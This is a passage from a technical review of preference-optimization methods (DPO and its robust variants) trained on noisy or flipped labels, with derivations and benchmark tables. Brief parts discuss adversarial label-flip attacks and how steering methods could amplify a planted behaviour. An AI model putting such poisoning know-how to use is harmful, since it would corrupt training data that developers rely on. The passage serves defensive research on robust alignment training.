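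In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to clean the activations themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They picked the features that best separate positive from negative examples, multiplied them by 10 to 100, converted the result back into activations, and then computed the mean difference as usual. On six concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the success rate by 2 to 16 percentage points, with the largest gain on political speech, from 20% to 36%. Each test had only 50 prompts, so the smallest gain is one answer, and trying many settings may have inflated the gains.

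Amplifying the other features instead generally made steering worse, which supports the idea that irrelevant features in the data do harm. But the method uses the labels to identify the relevant features. Random label flips shrink the gap between positive and negative examples by the same factor for every feature, so they should have little effect on which features are chosen. A planted behaviour is more dangerous, because its features would also separate the positive examples from the negative ones, and the method would amplify them too.

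## DPO trained on randomly flipped labels

A steering vector is an average computed once, whereas DPO weights all pairs equally only in its first step. After that, each pair's weight depends on how far the model already agrees with the label, so random flips do more harm the longer the model goes on fitting individual pairs. Several corrections change the weights to counter this. One of them, rDPO, does so by adding more of the mean difference to the loss.

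### How flipped pairs gain weight

Suppose that 20% of the pairs have randomly flipped labels and that each pair's features have two parts. The shared part, such as relevance, points the same way in every pair, while the private part, such as the names in the two answers, is unique to that pair. If the shared part contributes a margin of a to a correctly labelled pair, it contributes −a to a flipped one.

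At the start, *a* is 0 and every weight σ(−z) is 0.5. The correct pairs push *a* up with a total force of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the flipped pairs push it down with a total force of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. As *a* grows, the weight of each correct pair falls and that of each flipped pair rises. At *a* = 1.39, a correct pair has a weight of 0.2 and a flipped pair 0.8, so the two forces balance at 0.16 and *a* stops growing.

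The private parts keep changing because no other pair counteracts these changes. A flipped pair updates its private part with a weight of 0.8 and a correct pair with a weight of 0.2, so the model memorises flipped pairs four times as fast. Once the private part adds more than 1.39 to a flipped pair's margin, the model agrees with the wrong label.

Private features overlap in a real model, so what the model learns from a mislabelled pair about board games also changes its answers to other questions about games. If these features did not overlap, learning from the mislabelled pair would not affect new pairs.

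An experiment with images shows the end of this process. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit counts as better. They used the same logistic loss as DPO and went through the data 100 times. The table compares the network's accuracy on new pairs with the calculated accuracy of a model that has the same score on unflipped labels and answers each new pair by copying the label of one similar training pair.

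| Flip rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Copying one label | 89.8% | 81.8% | 73.9% | 65.9% | 58.0% |

The two rows agree to within a point, which strongly suggests that the network memorised its labels. The first column is also consistent with memorisation, because about 9% of the labels favoured the smaller digit before any flips. Nishimori and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model with the digit as the reward, which produces some labels of this kind.

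### Early stopping and β

Language models are usually trained on preference data for only one or two passes, so they have less chance to memorise it. The best evidence on stopping even earlier comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO's average reward was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from 600 to 1,000. With clean labels, it was 0.99 throughout.

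Stopping at 200 steps would therefore have been best. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the drop at 400, because the model had not yet seen any pair twice. With 16 pairs in each step, one pass through the data takes 625 steps. The partial recovery afterwards doesn't look like steady memorisation either. Individual reviews varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.43 at the lowest point.

A developer can use randomly flipped labels to decide when to stop training early. If a model ranks a share A of new pairs correctly and a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the model agrees with a share ε + (1 − 2ε)A of those labels. This agreement rises with A when ε is below 1/2, so the best model on clean labels is also the best on flipped ones, given enough test pairs.

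The evidence on β is less direct. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own solutions to problems and then trained on the resulting pairs, many of them presumably close to arbitrary. It solved 5.1% of problems at the first attempt with the usual β of 0.1, and 13.6% in the best configuration, which used β = 5. Plain supervised training still did better. The experiment did not control the flip rate, and the best configuration came from a search that also varied other settings.

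This is consistent with the earlier result that, for a log-linear policy, β doesn't change which pairs the optimum ranks wrongly, because β still changes how strongly a wrong ranking affects the text that the model writes. The margin is β times the change in the log-odds between the two answers. If the model ranks a pair wrongly with a margin of −1, the odds have moved towards the worse answer by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, at β = 0.1, but by only e^0.2, or about 1.2, at β = 5. A high β limits the benefit of correct rankings in the same way, so it can't be raised indefinitely. The error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for rDPO grows both as β approaches zero and as it becomes large.

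### When random flips do little harm

Reported losses range from small to severe. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), an October benchmark, reports that DPO's win rate against a copy trained on clean labels falls from 45.9% to 34.5% as more labels are flipped. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B for one pass on 20,000 pairs, and flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by only about five points on each of two datasets. However, they measured the win rate against answers from the dataset. Their models had also first learned to imitate preferred answers, and that training may account for much of the win rate.

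Im and Li derive conditions under which random flips hardly matter. Their theorem covers DPO and several relatives with other losses. It applies to a run that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, which resembles real fine-tuning more than the usual assumption of training to convergence. Each example is a prompt with the same two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". The prompts' features lie on a sphere, scattered around one centre where "yes" is right and around another where "no" is. Let d be the number of dimensions, N the number of examples, and γ a measure of how tightly the features cluster. If the centres are far enough apart and the flip rate satisfies

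ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N),

then with high probability the trained model misranks at most a share

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

of new examples, where C and c are constants. The flip rate doesn't appear in the second expression, so flips leave the guarantee unchanged until they reach the limit in the first.

The guarantee is much more useful when γ is large. With 512 dimensions, the exponential factor is about 10⁻¹⁵ for γ = 1, 0.06 for γ = 1/4 and 0.47 for γ = 1/8. The number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors. Random flips increase the number of examples the mean difference needs by the same factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which makes sense for a DPO run that stays near its starting direction. As the flip rate approaches 50%, the expected error rises almost linearly towards one half.

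Im and Li checked these predictions by fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on two behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation datasets, with flip rates from 0 to 50% and ten runs at each. The average features of statements for and against "willingness to make acausal trades" were 18.3 units apart, compared with 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy on the first behaviour withstood higher flip rates, while accuracy on the second soon began to decline steadily. The separation also depends on the model. It was smallest in Llama 3.2 3B, which was the least robust to flips, and largest in the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model, which was the most robust.

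These tasks are easier than ordinary preference data, where every prompt has its own pair of long answers. Im and Li still suggest measuring the separation before training and choosing a robust method such as Dr. DPO if the separation is small. They also expect the theorem to hold when flip rates vary by example, with ε as the average rate, but that can be true only if the rates are unrelated to the features. In the earlier example, where annotators made more mistakes on pairs with a short winning answer, the mean tilted by 22 degrees even though the average rate was 15% to 20%.

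### Label smoothing and the unbiased loss

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, trains on each pair as if its label were correct with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. Writing ℓ(z) for the DPO loss −log σ(z), and remembering that a flip turns z into −z, the new loss is

cDPO: (1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z).

This technique, called label smoothing, keeps the model from becoming too confident, because each pair's loss stops pushing its margin up once the margin reaches log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2. But it doesn't undo any flips. The smoothed loss equals the average DPO loss after a second round of flips at rate ε, so with ε = 0.2, labels with 20% flips act like labels with 32%.

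Chowdhury and colleagues looked for a loss L whose average over the flips equals the clean DPO loss. It has to satisfy two equations, one for each direction of the correct label:

(1 − ε) L(z) + ε L(−z) = ℓ(z),

(1 − ε) L(−z) + ε L(z) = ℓ(−z).

Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, and then subtracting, removes L(−z) and leaves the robust DPO loss:

rDPO: L(z) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

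With ε = 0.2 and a correct margin of 2, the loss is −0.54 if the label is correct and 2.79 if it is flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, which equals the DPO loss on the clean pair.

The two corrections look similar but push in opposite directions. Since log(1 + e^z) = z + log(1 + e^(−z)), ℓ(−z) equals ℓ(z) + z. Substituting this gives

cDPO: ℓ(z) + εz,  rDPO: ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

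cDPO and rDPO each add a term linear in z to the DPO loss. In a log-linear policy, the average of z over the data is the dot product of β(θ − θ₀) and the mean difference. The added term therefore penalises movement along the mean difference in cDPO and rewards it in rDPO.

The straight line changes every pair's gradient weight by the same amount. The table gives these weights for a flip rate of 20%. It also includes the unhinged loss 1 − z and the sigmoid loss σ(−z), one of the losses Nishimori and colleagues propose.

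| Loss | Weight | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−z) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| cDPO | σ(−z) − ε | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| rDPO | σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Unhinged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | σ(z)σ(−z) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Flipped labels reduce DPO's average weight from σ(−z) to σ(−z) − ε. rDPO restores it to σ(−z) by giving more weight to every pair, including the flipped ones. Because correct pairs outnumber flipped ones, the extra weight adds ε on average in the right direction. cDPO lowers the average below DPO's, to σ(−z) − 2ε(1 − ε).

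DPO weights a pair at z = −2 about 7.4 times as heavily as one at z = 2. For rDPO the ratio is 2.7 at ε = 0.2, 1.36 at ε = 0.4 and 1.03 at ε = 0.49. As ε approaches one half, all pairs get almost the same weight, as they do under the unhinged loss. For a given set of labels, raising the assumed flip rate therefore moves DPO towards their mean difference. If the assumed rate is correct, the small differences in weight still matter, because flips also shorten the mean difference. With unlimited data, rDPO then recovers the clean DPO solution, whether or not that solution ranks pairs as the mean difference does. It would then rank every pair correctly in the earlier example with three groups of vectors, where a logistic fit to flipped labels got half the pairs wrong.

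### What rDPO costs

Flipping a pair's label changes its rDPO loss more than its DPO loss, by z/(1 − 2ε) rather than z for a pair with margin z. The standard deviation due to flips is therefore 1.7 times as large for rDPO as for DPO at a flip rate ε of 20%, and five times as large at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a log-linear policy, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to guarantee the same reward as DPO trained on clean labels.

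The average covers all the flips that could have happened, but a model trains on only one set of them. The rDPO weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 2 at a flip rate of 40%, so raising the margin on a flipped pair always lowers the loss further. rDPO therefore does even less than DPO to stop a flexible model from memorising flipped labels when it sees each pair many times.

The method also needs the flip rate as an input. Suppose the true rate is 20% and every pair has a clear right answer. If the developer assumes 10%, the average weight is σ(−z) − 0.125, and the margins settle at 1.95 instead of DPO's 1.39, which removes part of the bias. If the developer assumes 30%, the average weight is σ(−z) + 0.25, which is positive at every margin, so training would raise the margins forever. The developer can choose the rate by accuracy on held-out pairs, even if some of their labels are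 flipped too. On HH-RLHF, Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best, although human readers had reversed 25% of the labels in a sample. The best setting therefore may not be an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

### Symmetric losses and one-sided noise

SymPO (symmetric preference optimization), Nishimori and colleagues' method, doesn't need to know the flip rate. It replaces ℓ with a loss for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, the condition that makes a loss immune to random flips. The unhinged loss meets this condition but reached only 77.7% accuracy on the digits with unflipped labels. SymPO instead uses the sigmoid loss σ(−z) or the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 and is flat on either side. Neither is convex, so gradient descent may not find the best solution.

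These losses resist memorisation because they are flat at both ends. All pairs start at z = 0, where the sigmoid loss gives them equal weight, so training begins along the mean difference. As the model learns the shared preference, flipped pairs move to large negative margins, where the sigmoid loss gives them almost no weight and DPO would give them nearly full weight. On the digits, accuracy at 20% flips was 85.6% with the sigmoid loss and 73.9% with the logistic loss. At 40% flips, it was 68.8% and 58.3%. A clean pair that the model ranks wrongly early in training also loses its weight, so the model may never learn difficult cases.

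Nishimori and colleagues prove that a model which minimises a symmetric loss ranks answers in the order of the true reward, and that this ranking is enough to improve on the reference model. The proof assumes unlimited data that covers every pair of answers, and a model that can represent any reward function. It guarantees only the order, because minimising a symmetric loss, unlike minimising the logistic loss, doesn't recover how much better one answer is than another.

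The immunity proof for symmetric losses requires equal flip rates for both labels. Nishimori and colleagues extend it to one-sided noise, where annotators flip a label with probability ε₁ if the first answer is better and ε₂ if the second is. The extension rests on a property of preference pairs. The model scores a pair by r(first) − r(second), so exchanging the two answers reverses the sign of the score. It also reverses the label, which leaves the margin and the loss unchanged. One can therefore toss a coin for every pair and exchange the answers on heads without affecting training. Afterwards the first answer is the better one in half of the pairs. If it was better in a share q of the original pairs, both labels now have the same flip rate:

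qε₁ + (1 − q)ε₂.

With q = 0.8, ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 0.5, for example, this is 10%.

The proof assumes that both flip rates are below one half and don't depend on the texts, and that the original order of the answers is unrelated to their content. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, which violates all of these conditions. Suppose the dataset always lists GPT-4 first and GPT-4 is better in 80% of the pairs. Then ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 1, and the formula gives 20%, which looks harmless. But every flip falls on a pair where GPT-3.5 gave the better answer. Tossing coins doesn't spread the flips over the other pairs, and no loss can recover a preference that is absent from the labels.

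### Dr. DPO and DPO-PRO

Distributionally robust optimisation usually prepares a model for the worst plausible version of its data by giving more weight to examples with a high loss. Flipped pairs tend to have a high loss, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that such reweighting can amplify systematically corrupted pairs. It also reports that aggressive settings reduce ranking quality even on clean labels.

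Dr. DPO, by Wu and colleagues, uses related mathematics but gives more weight to pairs that the model already agrees with. As set out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its loss is

−b · log( average of σ(z)^(1/b) ),

where b is a constant separate from DPO's β. Its gradient multiplies each pair's DPO weight σ(−z) by σ(z)^(1/b) and then rescales all the weights by a common factor. A very large b gives back ordinary DPO. At b = 1 the loss is −log of the average σ(z), and over a whole dataset this is lowest exactly where the average sigmoid loss σ(−z) is lowest. Dr. DPO with b = 1 therefore has the same solution as SymPO with the sigmoid loss, although the two methods come from different theories. In practice Dr. DPO takes its average over small batches, so the training runs differ somewhat.

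*DPO-PRO* applies robust optimisation only to the probability that one answer beats the other, and shows that this is equivalent to penalising overconfidence where the preference is weak. In a simplified version, if a share p of annotators prefers the first answer, the expected DPO loss at margin z is ℓ(z) + (1 − p)z. If p may be wrong by up to δ, the worst case adds δ|z|, which penalises large margins of either sign. With δ = 0.1, a preference of 95% leads to a margin of 1.7 instead of 2.9, and one of 60% leads to no preference at all. On standard benchmarks and a public-health task, *DPO-PRO* reports better robustness to noisy preferences than existing variants of DPO, with almost no extra computation.

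### The corrections in experiments

In August 2026, *PLC-DPO* compared several methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B against DPO trained on clean labels. As the flip rate rose from 5% to 30%, Dr. DPO's win rate fell from 51% to 34%, and rDPO's fell from 49% to 27%. The paper reports no result for ordinary DPO on the flipped labels, so Dr. DPO may still have helped. The test set has only 80 questions, so the sampling error is about 5 points. *PLC-DPO* cites a different paper for rDPO, by Park and colleagues, so that baseline may not be the unbiased loss.

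A July study with ten times as many test prompts gives clearer results. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, trained Llama 2 7B for one pass on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogues from HH-RLHF. GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers with DPO's on 800 prompts. The score in the table is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a method that does as well as DPO scores 1.

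| Task | Method | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | cDPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Summaries | rDPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Summaries | Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 |
| Dialogue | cDPO | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Dialogue | rDPO | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dialogue | Dr. DPO | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |

Label smoothing did worse than no correction at every flip rate, as expected, since it acts like a second round of flips. Dr. DPO clearly beat rDPO at 20% and 30%. At 40% it did barely better on dialogue and worse on summaries, perhaps because the model's agreement with a label is a less reliable guide when so many labels are wrong. Qu and colleagues also multiplied each pair's DPO loss by σ(z), which is close to Dr. DPO with b = 1. On summaries this scored 1.44, 1.53 and 1.37, almost the same as Dr. DPO.

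Nishimori and colleagues found much smaller differences between DPO, cDPO and rDPO. The table gives win rates in per cent against answers from the HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback datasets, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

| Method | HH: 0% | HH: 20% | HH: 40% | Ultra: 0% | Ultra: 20% | Ultra: 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
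| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss leads DPO by 5.2 points on UltraFeedback at 40% flips, but it already leads by 3 points with no added flips. It may be less affected by errors already in the data, or it may suit this task better. Added flips widen the lead by about 2 points on UltraFeedback and 1 on HH-RLHF. Nishimori and colleagues averaged over ten sets of sampled answers, which doesn't capture differences between training runs.

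Surprisingly, rDPO gained nothing here even though it received the true flip rate. One possible reason is that margins stayed small in a single pass. Near z = 0, DPO, cDPO and rDPO all weight the pairs almost equally, and an optimiser such as Adam largely cancels the difference in overall scale. Another possible reason is an error in the code. The paper's appendix prints the rDPO loss with a plus sign instead of a minus, which would turn it into a rescaled version of label smoothing. The appendix also swaps the two weights in the cDPO formula, which would train the model to prefer the worse answers. The cDPO results rule out that the code used this formula, so it is only a misprint, and the rDPO formula may be one too.

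rDPO had a clearer advantage in Chowdhury and colleagues' own experiments. On the film reviews with 40% flips, its average reward stayed at 0.99 from step 200 to step 1,000, equal to DPO on clean labels, while cDPO's was between 0.82 and 0.84. However, they had removed all pairs whose two reviews were close in sentiment, and the clear preferences that remained are the most favourable case for any correction. The same unbiased loss also helped when they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning. The reward was 0.94 with this loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.78 with neither, so label smoothing isn't always harmful.

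On HH-RLHF with no added flips, rDPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over its starting point by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%. The order was the same for GPT-2 large, with smaller gaps. The paper reports no margins of error for these figures.

### Flips that depend on content

All of these corrections rely on flips being unrelated to the texts. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested what happens when they aren't by training Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, once with random flips and once with flips that made shorter answers look better. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped based on length, Dr. DPO ranked test pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO. Dr. DPO can do well under random flips. In another of their experiments, Mistral 7B trained with Dr. DPO on 20% random flips had a win rate of 27.4% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 26.8% for DPO on clean labels.

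Dr. DPO's weights may explain why the bias towards short answers is worse. When many flips favour the same feature, the model learns that feature early, along with the real preference. Biased labels then match the model's preferences and get a high σ(z), so Dr. DPO gives them more weight, and gives less to correct labels on pairs where the longer answer is better. The sigmoid loss should have the same problem, since it has the same solution as Dr. DPO at b = 1.

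Knowing the flip rate doesn't solve the problem either, because rDPO corrects every pair by the same amount. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong when the better answer is longer, and none are wrong when it is shorter. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the average flip rate is 20%. With ε = 0.2, rDPO's average weight is then σ(−z) − 0.33 on the first kind and σ(−z) + 0.33 on the second. Training stops raising the margin of a typical pair of the first kind at 0.7 but raises the margin of the second kind without limit, so the bias towards short answers remains. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports the same limitation when an adversary chooses which labels to flip, with a correction based on the flip rate losing the advantage it had under random flips.

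## Finding and correcting the flipped pairs

Flipped pairs can't be identified from an average alone. If ten pairs have the difference vector (3, 0) and a flipped label turns one of them into (−3, 0), the mean becomes (2.4, 0). Ten correct pairs of (2.4, 0) have the same mean. A method that keeps the pairs separate can compare them and find the one that points the opposite way. Dropping or reversing that pair returns the mean to (3, 0).

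Finding the flipped pairs could save a lot of data. By the earlier sample-size rule, 100 pairs with 20 random flips estimate the direction of the mean about as precisely as 36 clean pairs. Dropping the flipped pairs leaves 80 clean ones, and reversing the flipped pairs instead gives 100. Judging pairs one at a time might also correct flips that favour one kind of answer, which rDPO's uniform correction leaves in place.

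### A reliability weight for every pair

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* introduces such a method, RW-DPO. It gives each pair an unknown weight w between 0 and 1 and changes the probability of the recorded label from σ(z) to

w σ(z) + (1 − w) σ(−z).

With w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with w = 0 it is DPO on the reversed pair. With w = 1/2 the probability is one half for any model, so the pair has no effect on training.

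Without further restrictions, the weights would explain away every disagreement, because w = 0 gives the lowest loss for any pair that the model ranks against its label. RW-DPO therefore charges for distrust. The penalty depends on u = −log w, which is zero for a fully trusted pair:

λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that.

The penalty starts with slope λ, so a mild disagreement is too small to offset the penalty for changing the weight, which stays at exactly 1. The slope then falls to zero, so the penalty for a complete reversal is finite even though −log 0 is infinite.

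Training alternates between the weights and the model:

1. Train with ordinary DPO for a while, keeping all weights at 1.
2. Divide each margin by a robust measure of the margins' spread to get a scaled margin s. This keeps the number of suspects from growing merely because training stretches the margins.
3. Leave the weight at 1 if s is at least −c, where c = log(1 + λ). Otherwise let t = tanh(|s|/2), let q be the slope of the penalty at the current weight, and set the new weight to q(1 + t) / (2t(1 + q)), or to 1 if that is smaller.
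4. Train the model further with these weights, and return to step 2.

If the slope q has reached zero, the formula gives a weight of 0, and the pair counts as reversed from then on. The paper's language-model experiments use c = 0.85 and a ≈ 4, and with these values q never reaches zero, so RW-DPO discounts suspect pairs without reversing any. A pair with s = −2 gets a weight of 0.66 at the first update and settles at 0.64. Even the most strongly contradicted pair's weight falls no lower than 0.54. Near z = 0, a pair's pull on the model is proportional to 2w − 1, so a weight of 0.64 leaves 28% of the pull the pair would have at full weight.

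### Why it wins while missing most flips

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random, and ran each setting three times. A reward model compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. The table gives the results after two passes through the data.

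| Flip rate | DPO: win rate | RW-DPO: win rate | Flips flagged | Good pairs flagged | Flags that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | – | – | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

RW-DPO beat DPO trained on clean labels at every flip rate, yet it missed about 70% of the flips, and at least half of the pairs it flagged were correctly labeled. If it had dropped every flagged pair, and those pairs were otherwise typical, the effective sample size under the sample-size rule would have been 21% larger than the full set's at a flip rate of 30%, 7% larger at 20% and 4% smaller at 10%. These gains seem too small to explain a 21-point lead over DPO.

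The results for plain DPO suggest another explanation. Random flips at rate ε multiply the mean difference by 1 − 2ε, so two passes at a flip rate of 30% should move the model about as far as 0.8 passes over clean data. The table sorts all eight DPO runs by this net number of passes.

| Net passes | Passes and flip rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | one pass, 30% | 26.4% |
| 0.6 | one pass, 20% | 30.1% |
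| 0.8 | one pass, 10% | 33.6% |
| 0.8 | two passes, 30% | 34.5% |
| 1.0 | one pass, 0% | 37.8% |
| 1.2 | two passes, 20% | 41.7% |
| 1.6 | two passes, 10% | 45.9% |
| 2.0 | two passes, 0% | 50.0% |

The win rate rises steadily with the net passes, and the two runs with 0.8 net passes are less than a point apart. So in this benchmark, flips seem to have hurt DPO mainly by slowing it down. Its accuracy at ranking clean test pairs is consistent with this, since it fell only from 66.7% without flips to 65.3% with 30% of pairs flipped.

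Training on any pair that RW-DPO flags, whether or not its label was flipped, would push the model away from what it has learned so far. Discounting these pairs lets the model move further in the direction it was already going, which would also explain the gain when no labels are flipped. After one pass over the unflipped labels, RW-DPO (with c = 0.5) scored 48.8%, almost as much as DPO scored after two passes.

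The results for *PLC-DPO*, which also corrects pairs individually, support the same conclusion. It averaged 54.0% across the three flip rates, against 54.1% for RW-DPO, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. The measurement of where corrections fell used only the final model. *PLC-DPO* reports better targeting over a whole training run, where a flipped pair got a higher flip score than an unmodified one 73% of the time.

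Moving further does not always improve a model. At a flip rate of 30%, RW-DPO ranked 61.2% of clean test pairs correctly, four percentage points fewer than DPO trained on the same labels. Ranking accuracy was a poor guide to answer quality in this test, since cDPO had the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate. But one reward model scored all the answers, and if it gives higher scores for a trait that grows with training, such as length, the win rates overstate the benefit.

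UltraFeedback may also contain many wrong labels. In *PLC-DPO*, a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of its labels. With no added flips, PLC-DPO beat DPO on UltraFeedback with an average win rate of 60.7%. On Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, which the paper considers comparatively clean, its win rates were only 50.6% and 50.2%. Existing errors explain that difference better than faster training does, though both may contribute. Training DPO on the flipped labels for more passes, or at a higher learning rate, would help separate their effects.

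### The limit of a single label

Even a perfect model couldn't find every flip. Suppose we know the true margin d of a pair, which is the reward gap between its answers, and want to know whether someone flipped the label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an unflipped label names the better answer with probability σ(|d|) and a flipped one with probability σ(−|d|). If both cases are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to suspect every label that names the worse answer. This rule fails when an honest annotator chose the worse answer, and also when a flip turned such a choice into the better answer. In either case the probability of error is

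σ(−|d|) = 1 / (1 + e^|d|).

The error is 27% for d = 1 and 4.7% for d = 3. When the answers are equally good, the rule is no better than chance. Identifying every flip among n pairs requires margins of about log n, which is 9.9 for the 19,852 pairs in the benchmark.

Real flip rates are usually below one half, which makes a label that names the worse answer weaker evidence of a flip. At a flip rate of ε, such a label is more likely to be a flip than an honest choice only if |d| exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 when ε is 10%. At that flip rate and d = 1, only 23% of the labels that name the worse answer are flips, so reversing them all would corrupt more labels than it corrected.

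Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* show that how well RW-DPO finds flipped pairs depends heavily on the margin. When only pairs with a margin of at least 3.5 were flipped, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped pairs and 0.8% of the correctly labeled ones. Its estimated direction was 5.3 degrees from the true one, compared with 8.6 degrees for DPO and 4.5 degrees for a fit to the correct labels. This is the best evidence for judging pairs individually, and the simulated errors resemble careless clicks on easy questions.

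With random flips on pairs of all margins, the angle was 21.7 degrees for RW-DPO and 21.9 for DPO. RW-DPO brought the length of the estimated vector much closer to the true length, but so did a single correction applied to the whole dataset. RW-DPO also helped only modestly when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to quality and tilted the direction. In that case, the average angle was 32.4 degrees for RW-DPO and 33.9 for DPO, far above the 8.8 degrees with correct labels.

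Collecting more labels for the same pair can lower the error. Suppose the annotation tool swaps two answers, so that every label for that pair is reversed. Using the majority of three labels instead of one lowers the error from 27% to 18% when d = 1, and from 4.7% to 0.7% when d = 3. With five labels, it falls to 12% and 0.1%, respectively. Repeated labels are also the only way to measure partial reliability, such as w = 0.7, for an individual pair without further assumptions.

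If the fault lies with one annotator instead, labels from other people show which answer most people prefer, without relying on the model's predictions. They can't show whether that annotator slipped, but knowing the majority preference is more useful for training.

### Dropping, capping and reversing

The simplest of the other methods is to drop suspect pairs. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training the model and removing the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. Its loss combines DPO's with the sigmoid loss, so a strongly contradicted pair has less influence than in DPO. In a test on Reddit summaries, 60% of the removed pairs had flipped labels, compared with 34% when DPO's own loss picked the pairs. *ROPO* keeps using the removed pairs' prompts by having the model write new answers to them and training it to prefer an original answer to a new one. This needs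 no label, but it assumes that even the worse original answer is better than the model's new one.

In Liang and colleagues' results, ROPO's new loss helps more than its filtering, although they call the filtering the most effective part. With 40% flips on UltraFeedback, the new loss raised Mistral 7B's win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Filtering raised it further to 88.1%, and the new answers lowered it slightly to 87.7%. ROPO is guaranteed to converge as it alternates between its two steps, because neither step can raise the total loss. Convergence doesn't mean that the removed pairs are mislabeled, since with a fixed quota the method would remove a fifth of even a clean dataset.

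A loss can also reduce a suspect pair's influence without removing the pair. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, propose Hölder-DPO, which multiplies a pair's DPO weight by σ(z)^γ for some positive γ. They prove that a flipped pair's influence vanishes as its margin becomes very negative. Dr. DPO's weights, as given in the previous section, fall to zero in the same way, although Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the methods without this property.

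Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones, if the correct model would give flipped labels a probability near zero. That assumption is reasonable for clear-cut pairs, but for a pair with a true margin of 1, a label naming the worse answer still has a probability of 27%. Fujisawa and colleagues applied the method to HH-RLHF and found that removing the pairs it flagged improved the results of several training methods.

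*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents R3M, which adds a shift to each pair's margin and a penalty of λ per unit of shift to the loss. The best shift raises every margin below log(1/λ − 1) to that value, where the gradient weight is λ, so no pair's weight can exceed λ. With λ = 0.2, all pairs start with a weight of 0.2 and keep it until their margins pass 1.39, so training follows the mean difference for longer than in DPO.

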